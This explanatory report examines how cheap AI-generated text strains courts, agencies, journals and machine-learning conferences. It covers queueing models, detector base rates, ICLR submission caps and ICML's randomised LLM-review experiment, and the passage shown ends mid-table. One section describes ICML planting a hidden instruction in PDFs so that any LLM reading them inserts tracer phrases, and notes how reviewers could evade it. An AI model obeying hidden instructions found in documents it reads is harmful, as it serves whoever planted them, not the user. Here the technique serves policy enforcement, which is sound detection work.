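# Can institutions keep up with AI? Oversight when AI output outgrows the capacity to check it

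## Why cheap AI output strains institutions

Courts, scientific journals, universities and government agencies need someone to read each written submission and decide what to do with it. An institution's review capacity is the number of submissions it can check properly in a given time with the people and tools it has. Many institutions never needed a strict limit on submissions, because writing a lawsuit, a research paper or a detailed complaint took time, money, skill and patience. These demands, usually called friction, kept many people from submitting anything.

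Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write competent-looking text in seconds. They help much less with checking, because a reader still has to verify the facts and the argument. A capacity gap is the amount by which incoming work exceeds what an institution can review.

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 activities where this may be happening, from insurance claims and patent applications to letters to elected officials. His evidence ranges from peer-reviewed studies to blog posts. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) argues that peer review and grant panels exist to ration the attention of qualified people. Lovén adds that much of the strain is older than AI, since submissions to the main machine-learning conferences had already grown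 several-fold over a decade. A rise in submissions after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is therefore weak evidence of AI's influence by itself.

### When a submission is worth making

A simple model of demand, which Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, apply to public services, has people submitting when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost. In symbols, a person submits when

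p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost of submitting.

A $1,000 claim with a 2% chance of success has an expected value of $20. If preparing the claim costs $500 in fees and lost time, filing it makes no sense. If an LLM cuts that cost to $5, filing it yields an expected gain of $15, even though the merits of the claim haven't changed.

The same inequality means a claim is worth filing only if its chance of success, p, exceeds c/V. When the cost falls from $500 to $5, that threshold falls from 50% to 0.5%. People whose chances lie between those figures now have a reason to file, and the size of the surge depends on how many of them there are.

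The inequality leaves out the institution's cost. Suppose checking the 2% claim takes $200 of a clerk's time. The claimant spends $5 to gain $20 on average, and has no reason to consider the $200 the institution spends.

Real people are less calculating than the model assumes. Schmitz and colleagues point out that stigma and discouragement keep individuals from making worthwhile claims, though the model often describes whole populations well. As a precedent from before LLMs, they cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports. AI can also change the other side of the inequality. A better-drafted application may raise p, and a tool that finds every entitlement may raise V. Companies that file claims for others in return for a share of the money can repeat the calculation thousands of times.

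### The valid claims that friction kept out

There is a good case that some of this extra demand is welcome. A person with a 40% chance of winning the same $1,000 can expect $400 on average, so a $500 cost deters them as well as the person with a 2% chance.

The effort of making a claim also differs from person to person. Someone who knows the procedure may prepare a claim in an hour, while someone who reads the official language badly may need weeks or a paid adviser. Schmitz and colleagues divide the burden into learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the emotional toll of dealing with officials, and they argue that AI can reduce all three. They write that this friction falls hardest on poorer and less digitally literate people, and that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain it because it holds down the number of claims. Budgets can come to depend on this,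 as in the UK, where the Department for Work and Pensions ties its benefit budgets to the share of eligible people who claimed in the past. On this view, a surge in claims partly reflects legitimate demand that already existed but was not visible.

How far the argument applies depends on who the new claimants are. If filing had been equally hard for everyone and everyone stood to win the same amount, making it easier would bring in only claims weaker than those already being filed. If filing had been much harder for some people than for others, the newcomers may include many people with strong claims whom the difficulty had deterred. Reviewers can distinguish these cases by the success rate of the new claims, though not by the number of submissions, if they have time to judge the claims properly. People with good claims also lose out if the queue ahead of them becomes long enough.

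### How delay grows near full capacity

Delay does not rise in step with demand. In the simplest model of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average time that a case spends in the system is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured over the same period. As the course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare stress, W covers the wait and also the time that the check itself takes. For an office that can handle 100 cases a week, the formula gives the following results.

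| Arrivals per week | Average number of cases in the system | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 weeks (1.4 days) |
| 99 | 99 | 1 week |
| 101 | no stable average | no stable average |

Increasing arrivals from 80 to 95 makes the average time four times as long, and increasing them from 95 to 99 multiplies it by another five. The formula holds only while arrivals stay below capacity, so it doesn't apply at 101. At that level, the backlog grows in the long run by one case a week for as long as the excess lasts.

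The model rests on strong assumptions. Png (2003) lists a single server, unlimited waiting room, an endless supply of potential cases, and random gaps between arrivals and random handling times that both follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones). The results are also long-run averages. A real court has several judges, a conference gets most of its papers just before a deadline, and some people give up waiting. The table therefore shows the general shape of the curve but is not a forecast for any particular office. The result for overload requires much weaker assumptions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, proves that a backlog grows without bound whenever the review time required exceeds the time available on average over the long run.

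The argument also assumes that capacity stays fixed, which matters a great deal in practice because reviewers under pressure can give a case twenty minutes when it needs an hour. The queue then disappears but the quality of the checking falls, so a short waiting time is poor evidence that an institution is coping. Lovén describes institutions that decay from the inside in this way, often before anyone notices, while the counts of submissions, reviews and citations carry on as before.

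### More submissions and longer submissions

Submissions can surge in number or in complexity. More complex submissions take longer to check, which reduces how many the staff can handle. If every case in the office above took 10% longer, the staff could handle about 91 cases a week instead of 100. A steady 95 arrivals a week would then overload the office, with no change in its intake figures.

LLMs can increase both the number and the complexity of submissions. They let more people write a formal complaint, and they make each complaint longer and more legalistic. Complexity may be the more common problem in government. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 suspected surges and found increased complexity in 90% of them and a rise in number in 60%. However, officials notice odd-looking text more easily than they can trace a rise in volume to AI, so those shares may partly reflect what people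 are able to spot. The distinction matters in practice because a cap on submissions per person may limit their number but does nothing about a complaint that runs to hundreds of pages.

### Checking decisions that AI makes

In all of these cases, the institution has to read what outsiders write with AI. Other institutions, such as a benefits agency whose software approves or refuses claims, have to oversee decisions that AI systems make. There, the organisation that runs the software controls the volume, not the entry rule, and it can raise the number of decisions at very little cost. A capacity gap may not show up as a queue, because the decisions can take effect even if nobody has reviewed them.

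Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* using two costs that fall at different rates. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable, a firm gains by deploying unverified systems, since it keeps the profit while other people carry much of the risk. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI takes over that work first.

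This model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much checking firms have given up. Its central premise also holds more strongly in some fields than in others. Human time limits the checking of a hiring decision far more than the checking of a calculation that a computer can repeat.

### What happened to cover letters

Besides holding down numbers, friction made some actions informative. Economists call an action a signal when observers can learn something from it because it is hard to do, and harder for some people than for others. A cover letter that dealt closely with a particular job used to be evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement and was willing to make an effort. If anyone can produce such a letter with almost no effort, an employer learns little from receiving one.

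The best direct evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term jobs. In April 2023 it gave members on its higher-priced plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job post. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs over eight months around the launch. They measured how closely each letter was tailored to its job post by keyword overlap, giving rarer words more weight. Before the launch, a letter tailored one standard deviation more closely than average was associated with a 17% higher chance of winning the job.

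Using the AI letter-writing tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written the most generic letters benefited most from access to it. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute. Employers reacted in the first month. The link between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, fell by 51.8%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. That shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

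The link with callbacks also weakened, by about 36%, for letters that workers wrote without the platform's tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT. Others presumably wrote their own letters but got less credit because employers could not distinguish those letters from AI-written ones.

The fall in the signal is measured by comparing the periods before and after Freelancer.com launched its tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before that launch, so it is safer to attribute the fall to AI writing in general, with the platform's tool as one part of it. The number of applications did not surge, possibly because Freelancer.com limits how many bids a member can make each month. A signal can therefore lose most of its value even when a cap keeps the number of applications steady.

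It is harder to tell whether employers ended up with worse workers. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, wages or the share of jobs that workers completed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. In that simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect depends largely on how well a work history can replace a letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. If so, employers could fill as many jobs as before and still choose worse people. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large drop in quality, at least in the first few months. First-time job seekers and college applicants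 have no such work history, so the loss of the letter could matter more for them.

### AI-text detectors and the base rate

An institution that can no longer judge the effort behind a text may try to find out whether a person wrote it. AI-text detectors estimate this, and the best make few mistakes on text that is wholly human or wholly AI-written. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on peer reviews, researchers' assessments of a paper before publication. The commercial detector GPTZero caught 95.8% of the fully AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. Its competitor Pangram did better, though both companies may have trained their products on the human reviews in the test.

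How far to trust a detector's flag depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-written. Suppose an institution runs a detector with GPTZero's error rates on 10,000 texts, of which 100 are AI-written. The detector correctly flags about 96 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 human texts, or 99, so more than half of the flagged texts were written by humans. If 5,000 of the texts were AI-written, the same detector would produce 4,790 correct flags and 50 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong.

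In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the AI detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT and 56% of those in 2025, although the programme forbade AI. If the false positive rate stayed the same, at most one in 70 of the applicants flagged in 2025 was a false alarm. Human readers were much less accurate. In an experiment with five admissions officers, about a third of the essays they suspected of being AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, so an applicant can lose marks because of a wrong guess and never find out.

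Detectors also have trouble with text that mixes human and AI writing, and a high base rate doesn't fix this. Many institutions allow authors to polish their own writing with AI but forbid them to have AI write it. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero classed about 3% of human reviews as AI-written after an LLM had polished them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for the abstracts of scientific papers. The same two detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an LLM reworked the prose, they flagged 38% and 64% of those abstracts, and 49% and 80% of more recent ones.

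The instructions to the LLM probably explain much of the gap. Saha's team told it to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter, while Karr's team asked for a rewrite with at least some changes. An author who asks a chatbot to "improve" a paragraph may get either kind of edit without noticing which. Saha and colleagues conclude that institutions cannot currently enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing.

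## Machine-learning conferences: limits on papers and duties to review

Machine-learning conferences have had to write and enforce rules on AI use while their workload multiplied. In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. Researchers submit full papers by a deadline, other researchers assess them, and an acceptance counts towards jobs, grants and promotion. The largest machine-learning conferences are ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems).

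Each paper goes to three or four reviewers, who score it and write comments without knowing who the authors are. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision to the program chairs, who run the conference. The chairs can also desk-reject a paper, or turn it down for breaking a rule, usually before the review is complete. Reviewing is unpaid, and there are no longer enough volunteers, so the conferences now require many authors to review other people's papers in order to submit their own. These authors are called reciprocal reviewers.

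### The load at ICLR

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to ICLR's retrospective. Submissions rose 68% from the year before. ICLR's fact sheet shows that the list of reviewers grew by only 18%, though the organisers nearly doubled the number of area chairs, from 823 to 1,634.

ICLR 2027 received far more submissions, but the exact number is uncertain. In October, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000. Hiemstra shared a social media post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined, but Hiemstra cited no announcement by ICLR. Public records suggest fewer complete papers. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) count 40,458 papers with public ratings on 6 November, plus 1,682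 desk rejections and 492 withdrawals, for a total of about 42,600. That is roughly 17,000 fewer than Hiemstra's figure. ICLR asks for an abstract several days before the full paper, so much of the difference may be abstracts for which no paper was uploaded.

Even by the lower count, the number of reviewed papers more than doubled in a year, from 18,791 to 40,458. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews alone took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

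Nobody has established how much of this growth comes from AI. The number of reviewed papers was already growing by 54% a year between 2023 and 2025, and on that trend the 2027 conference would have had about 26,400. The 14,000 papers above that trend arrived when AI writing tools were widespread, but Arbuzov and colleagues say their data do not test whether the tools caused the increase. Rejected papers are also resubmitted to later conferences, so one large intake can add to the next. ICLR's chairs think much of the longer-term growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter. They add that people who cannot check a paper's main claims can now generate "paper-shaped objects".

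### Fewer reviews for each paper

ICLR met part of the demand by collecting slightly fewer reviews per paper. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, counted the submissions and reviews in the public records for 2025 and 2026. Submissions grew by 69.8% and reviews by 62.3%, so the average number of reviews per paper fell from 4.005 to 3.829.

Xing and Brian count 19,814 submissions for 2026, 289 more than the organisers report. They include every withdrawn or desk-rejected paper, while the organisers count only valid, correctly formatted submissions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, also compiled outside the conference, has almost the same total as theirs and lists 903 desk rejections, while the organisers report 779. Dividing the organisers' number of reviews by their number of submissions gives 3.90 reviews per paper, compared with Xing and Brian's 3.829. Desk-rejected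 papers had only 2.91 reviews on average, and leaving out the 903 on Paper Copilot's list would raise Xing and Brian's average to about 3.87. The average for papers that stayed in the process therefore fell less than Xing and Brian's figure suggests.

The cut for 2027 was much larger. By 6 November, papers had an average of 3.09 reviews, compared with the three requested in the guide for area chairs. ICLR also reduced its rating scale from six levels to four.

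Arbuzov and colleagues use a simple statistical model to estimate how such changes affect decisions. Each paper has a quality s, and a reviewer's reading of it is

x = s + e

where e is a random error. If the variance of the errors is v times the variance of quality, the readings of two reviewers correlate at 1/(1 + v). The first-round ratings imply v = 2.73 for 2023, a correlation of 0.27, and v = 4.21 for 2027, a correlation of 0.19. They then simulated each year's conference, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest average scores. The simulated 2023 conference rejected 13% of the papers whose quality put them in the top tenth, and the 2027 conference rejected 25%. If new reviewers repeated the 2027 conference, only 47% of the accepted papers would get in again.

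Most of the recent decline comes from how ICLR handled the load. Between 2026 and 2027, the share of accepted papers that were truly in the top 32% fell from 63.9% to 58.5%. Noisier ratings explain only 0.7 of those 5.4 percentage points. Fewer reviews and the coarser rating scale explain the rest, partly because about a fifth of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at the cut-off.

These results come from a model in which a paper's "quality" is whatever its reviewers have in common, which may include a shared mistake. The simulation also selects papers on first-round scores, while a real area chair reads the comments and the rebuttal. The real ratings cast doubt on one popular explanation, that overloaded reviewers became careless, because disagreement between reviewers of the same paper did not increase from 2023 to 2025. The change was at the top of the scale, where the share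 of ratings that were 8, a clear acceptance, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. More papers were therefore close to the cut-off, either because fewer submissions stood out or because reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

Giving every 2027 paper as many reviews as a 2026 paper received would take about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 working years. In the simulation, the extra reviews raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

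### ICLR's limits for 2027

ICLR introduced two limits on submissions for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and an author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a researcher needs an accepted paper at one of 24 listed venues. All other submissions must include a qualified author who registers to write at least three reviews. Anyone with three or more submissions must write six reviews, and ICLR can desk-reject all of that person's papers if the reviews are not submitted.

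In its post on the new policies, ICLR justifies the limits with figures from 2026. About 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other submissions. The chairs stress that some of these papers were excellent, which is why they chose to limit them rather than ban them. They set the general cap high to protect junior researchers in large groups, who may not control how many papers their supervisor joins.

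Neither limit directly affects many people. Xing and Brian applied the rules to the 2026 submissions and found that 101 of 64,648 authors had more than 20 papers, with a maximum of 54. Their papers beyond the 20th add up to 721, counting a shared paper once for each of these authors, so the cap would have affected under 4% of submissions even if none were shared. The chairs report that about 40% of the submissions without a reviewer had authors who submitted several such papers. These were about 8% of all submissions, and the one-paper limit would still have let each of those authors keep one.

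Xing and Brian also find that only 8.7% of the 2026 papers had no author with a qualifying publication. The chairs' figure of 20% counts papers whose authors did not serve on the committee. Many teams evidently had someone who could review but did not, so the rules may do more to recruit reviewers than to keep papers out.

### Who does the reviewing, and how authors could avoid the limits

If every author had done the minimum, the new duty to review would have covered 84.2% of the reviews needed for the 2026 submissions. The burden is uneven, since 81.4% of authors would owe no reviews. To compare the rest, Xing and Brian divide the reviews a paper needs equally among its authors. With 3.829 reviews and 5.682 authors per paper, each author accounts for 0.674 reviews per submission. On that basis, the rules have the following effects on authors who must review.

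| Papers per author | Reviews owed | Reviews that the author's share of the papers requires | Owed ÷ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 4.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.02 | 2.97 |
| 9 | 6 | 6.07 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 6 | 13.48 | 0.45 |

An author with 20 papers therefore owes no more reviews than an author with three. But as a group, authors with three or more papers would still supply about 24,000 more reviews than their share requires. Most of the shortfall comes from the large majority of authors who owe no reviews.

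The schedule also creates odd incentives. A third paper doubles the duty from three reviews to six, but the fourth to the twentieth add nothing, so some authors may stop at two and others may as well submit everything they have. The rule on qualified reviewers has a bigger loophole. A team without a qualified reviewer can submit only one paper, but it can submit 20 if it adds one to its author lists. Under Xing and Brian's assumptions, the lead author benefits from this unless the extra name reduces their credit for each paper by 95%. ICLR's chairs acknowledge the risk of such "gift authorships" and ask people to report them. ICLR's author guidelines forbid adding authors after the abstract deadline, but teams can still add a gift author before then.

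A team that recruits a qualified co-author also risks having its paper rejected if that person fails to review. In the 2026 data, 899 submissions had only one qualified author, who was on at least three papers, so one person's failure to review could have led to the rejection of all that person's papers. This analysis covers authors who had not yet seen the rules, so it cannot show how many will exploit them.

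The number of papers under review more than doubled in the first year of the limits, though it might have grown even more without them. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* argues that caps change how many papers arrive and who reviews them, but not how a conference reaches a decision from noisy reviews. The same team's earlier paper, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), notes that caps are spreading, with a limit of 25 papers per author at the computer vision conference CVPR. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 per author, or three for those who have never had a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS.

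Outlets without annual deadlines have also set limits. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced yearly quotas per author in June 2026. One of its editors later chose ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. The preprint site arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, announced in October 2025 that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere.

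### The ICML experiment on AI use by reviewers

Conferences could also try to increase capacity by letting reviewers use AI. ICML tested the effect of allowing this in a randomised experiment in 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The conservative rule banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

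Authors and reviewers stated their preferences first, and the organisers overrode none of them. Authors of 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers insisted on the ban. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 of the other 16,877 papers (10%) and placed them under the ban as well. They also randomly assigned reviewers who had accepted either rule, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. As a result, 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, so the researchers could compare the two groups' reviews of the same paper.

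The choice of rule made almost no difference to the results. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive rule, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. On the 940 shared papers, the average scores from the two groups of reviewers differed by 0.002 points. Reviewers' confidence in their judgements hardly changed either. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly better in comparisons between papers, but not in comparisons between reviewers of the same paper.

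Many reviewers broke the rule they were under, so the experiment compares two rules rather than reviews with and without AI. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted to using an LLM. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% used one, and 36.5% reported a use that the rule forbade, such as asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said it was unclear what was allowed.

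The true rate under the ban may be even higher, because the survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught. The AI-text detector Pangram classed only 48% of a sample of reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% for those assigned to the permissive rule. Some of the rest may be human reviews that the reviewers had only run through a grammar tool, which the ban allowed.

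The experiment's estimate of how LLM use affects scores depends on how much the ban reduced that use. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071. If the ban stopped 69% of reviewers from using an LLM, as the survey suggests, then using one shifts a score by about a tenth of a point at most. If the ban changed only 13% of reviews, as Pangram's figures suggest, an effect of half a point would still fit the data. The average difference could also be small because AI causes errors in both directions, raising some papers' scores and lowering others'.

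About three quarters of the reviewers who used an LLM said it saved them time. The study did not measure their hours, so it does not show how much reviewing capacity ICML gained.

### Rejecting papers over AI use

ICML enforced its ban by hiding an instruction in each PDF that an LLM would read but a person would not see. It told the LLM to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the program chairs and their colleagues (Agarwal, Dudik et al.), puts the chance of even one false match among all reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match.

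The test caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The chairs said they were enforcing a promise, not judging the quality of the reviews, because everyone under the ban had chosen it or agreed to either rule. But the rejections also penalized co-authors, and area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews.

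A reviewer could escape detection by rewriting the output or removing the instruction, and the method was public for most of the review period. The 506 people caught were under 5% of the reviewers under the ban, far below the 22.5% who later admitted to using an LLM. Several survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Some argued that unenforceable rules punish only honest reviewers. Others argued that a complete ban is the only defensible rule because any permitted use will gradually expand.

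ICLR had been more cautious for its 2026 conference. It ran detectors on papers and reviews but, as it explained in November 2025, acted only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or an invented reference. Software searched the papers for references to publications that do not exist, and ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it. Requiring people to confirm problems protects authors from a detector's mistakes but uses area chairs' scarce time.

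NeurIPS relied much more on a detector in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new research. The track required people to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it classes as AI-written. The chairs chose passages of about 100 words, a third of the usual length, which made the test less sensitive but better at locating AI use. They desk-rejected 178 of the 969 submissions, normally without appeal:

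- 77 papers because Pangram classed at least 90% of the text as AI-written
- 79 papers with a share of at least 80% and another warning sign, such as a second rejected paper by one of the authors
- 22 papers with a share of at least 50% whose authors had denied AI use or not declared it

Another 123 teams had until 15 June to prove, with earlier versions of the paper, that AI had not added substantive content. The chairs justified this mainly by arguing that authors who submit AI-written text push the work of verifying it onto reviewers. They admitted that people who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from people who break the policy. They said the responsible users should keep records, so that the research community doesn't have to do the work of telling the groups apart.

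There is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags purely human writing. Among 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, none reached a share of 50%. The evidence is weaker for human text polished with AI, which the policy permitted. The chairs tried each type of editing on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits. But ten passages without a flag are compatible with an error rate as high as about 25%, and Karr and colleagues' tests on abstracts found far more flags after an LLM had reworked the prose. Requiring a high share across the whole paper gives authors some protection from false flags, but less if they polished every paragraph in the same way, because the same error could recur throughout. The 22 teams whom the chairs rejected at the 50% threshold had the least protection.

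### How reliable AI reviews are

Many reviewers already have AI write their reviews. The maker of Pangram, an AI-text detector, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, or some 16,000 reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites the figure as an industry analysis without peer review. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but a false positive rate of 1% would not change an estimate this large by much.

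In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether an AI reviewer gives the same paper the same score each time. As Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*, they collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, running each review ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

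Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would meet it for only about 54% of papers. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Human reviewers differ more from one another. *DeepInstructor* (2026) finds that only 33.9% of pairs of ICLR reviewers gave a paper the same score, but this comparison favors the AI because it compares one model's repeated scores with scores from two different people.

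Replacing one AI model with another changes the verdict far more. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. The strictest rated 7% of them as a weak accept or better, and the most generous rated 99% that way. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. If a conference used AI scores directly, its choice of model would therefore determine much of the outcome.

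Consistency can also mislead, because a reviewer that rejects every submission is perfectly consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI models to grade research done by AI agents. Each model graded every submission four times. Claude Opus 5.5 kept to one overall grade for 57.7% of them, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 86.5%. GPT-6 Astra's results for the later stages of grading were also identical across runs, partly because it had passed no submission through the earlier stages.

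A more useful test is whether an AI review predicts what other experts think. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) ran this test on ICLR 2027 submissions with three human reviews. Across 36,464 papers, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On a sample of 99 papers, the correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human. On another sample, it was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for a single human. The samples are small, and the confidence intervals for all three differences just include zero, but the results suggest that a current model can predict the other reviewers' opinion at least as well as another human reviewer can.

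How well a model's scores predict acceptance depends heavily on the form of the score. For ICLR 2026 papers, ordinary ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. When the models gave percentiles instead, a randomly chosen accepted paper ranked above a randomly chosen rejected one 66% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72% for GPT-6 Astra. Agreement with human reviewers is also an imperfect standard, because the reviewers agree so little with each other. If one model reviewed every paper, its blind spots would affect the whole conference, whereas the errors of thousands of separate reviewers partly cancel out.

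Organisers have so far given AI reviews a limited role. In July 2026, TMLR began adding an AI review to every submission, alongside the human reviews, to assess only whether the work is sound. AISTATS 2027 does the same for factual correctness. Its human reviewers cannot see the AI review while they write their own, but they and the area chairs can use it in the later discussion. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial of clearly labelled AI reviews, and 30% opposed one.

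ICLR has kept AI feedback out of its decisions. For a week in September 2026, it offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which looks for errors and unclear writing before submission. Only the authors see the results, according to *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026). After an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments. These figures cover only people who chose to use the tool and answer a survey, and they do not measure whether reviewers then needed less time. A paper with fewer errors should be easier to check, but the tool may also help authors submit work they would otherwise have held back.

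## Academic journals: more manuscripts, the same reviewers

Journals accept submissions all year, and their editors can reject weak papers before any reviewer sees them. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, a managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and similar problems. A deputy editor and then a senior editor assess it, and either can reject it without review (a desk rejection). After review, the senior editor rejects the paper or invites the authors to revise and resubmit it. The system runs largely on volunteers.

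*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by the four editors on the journal's AI task force, examines how submissions changed after ChatGPT. It analyses all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews.

### Growth in submissions at Organization Science

The editors estimated AI use by running each abstract through the detector Pangram, which gave it a score from 0 to 100%. Pangram usually treats an abstract as a single passage, so the score mixes the detector's confidence with its estimate of how much AI contributed, and a score of 70% does not mean AI wrote 70% of the words. Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT's release scored low. The editors also scored 230 full manuscripts and found that high-scoring abstracts usually belonged to papers with heavy AI use throughout, though individual papers varied a lot.

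The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was released about halfway through it, so the figure doesn't compare submissions before and after the release. After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions with scores below 15% fell, while the number with higher scores rose enough to offset that fall and account for the whole increase.

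The task force concludes that AI caused the growth, and its follow-up essay in Organization Science, *More Versus Better, Part III*, calls the analyses "unambiguous" on this point. The design cannot establish that, because a detector shows how authors wrote an abstract but not whether they would have submitted the paper without AI. Suppose the number of researchers grew for unrelated reasons while many existing authors began to polish their abstracts with ChatGPT. The journal would then receive fewer low-scoring submissions, more high-scoring ones and more in total, as it did. Karr and colleagues' tests on abstracts showed that polishing alone can raise scores considerably.

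Comparing universities gives somewhat better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals then rose strongly, and matched them with 48 schools that had a similar earlier record but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 0.10 more per school in the first group than in the second, or about 1.2 papers a year. Nearly all of the difference came from abstracts with scores above 15%. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the estimate falls to 0.07 a month. The results fit the idea that AI has the largest effect where universities reward the number of publications, although other changes at those schools could have contributed.

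### What happened to the AI-written papers

Since ChatGPT's release, papers with heavy AI use have done worse than others. This suggests that AI has not mainly helped good researchers who struggled with the writing, because their papers would have been expected to do about as well as others.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
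| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
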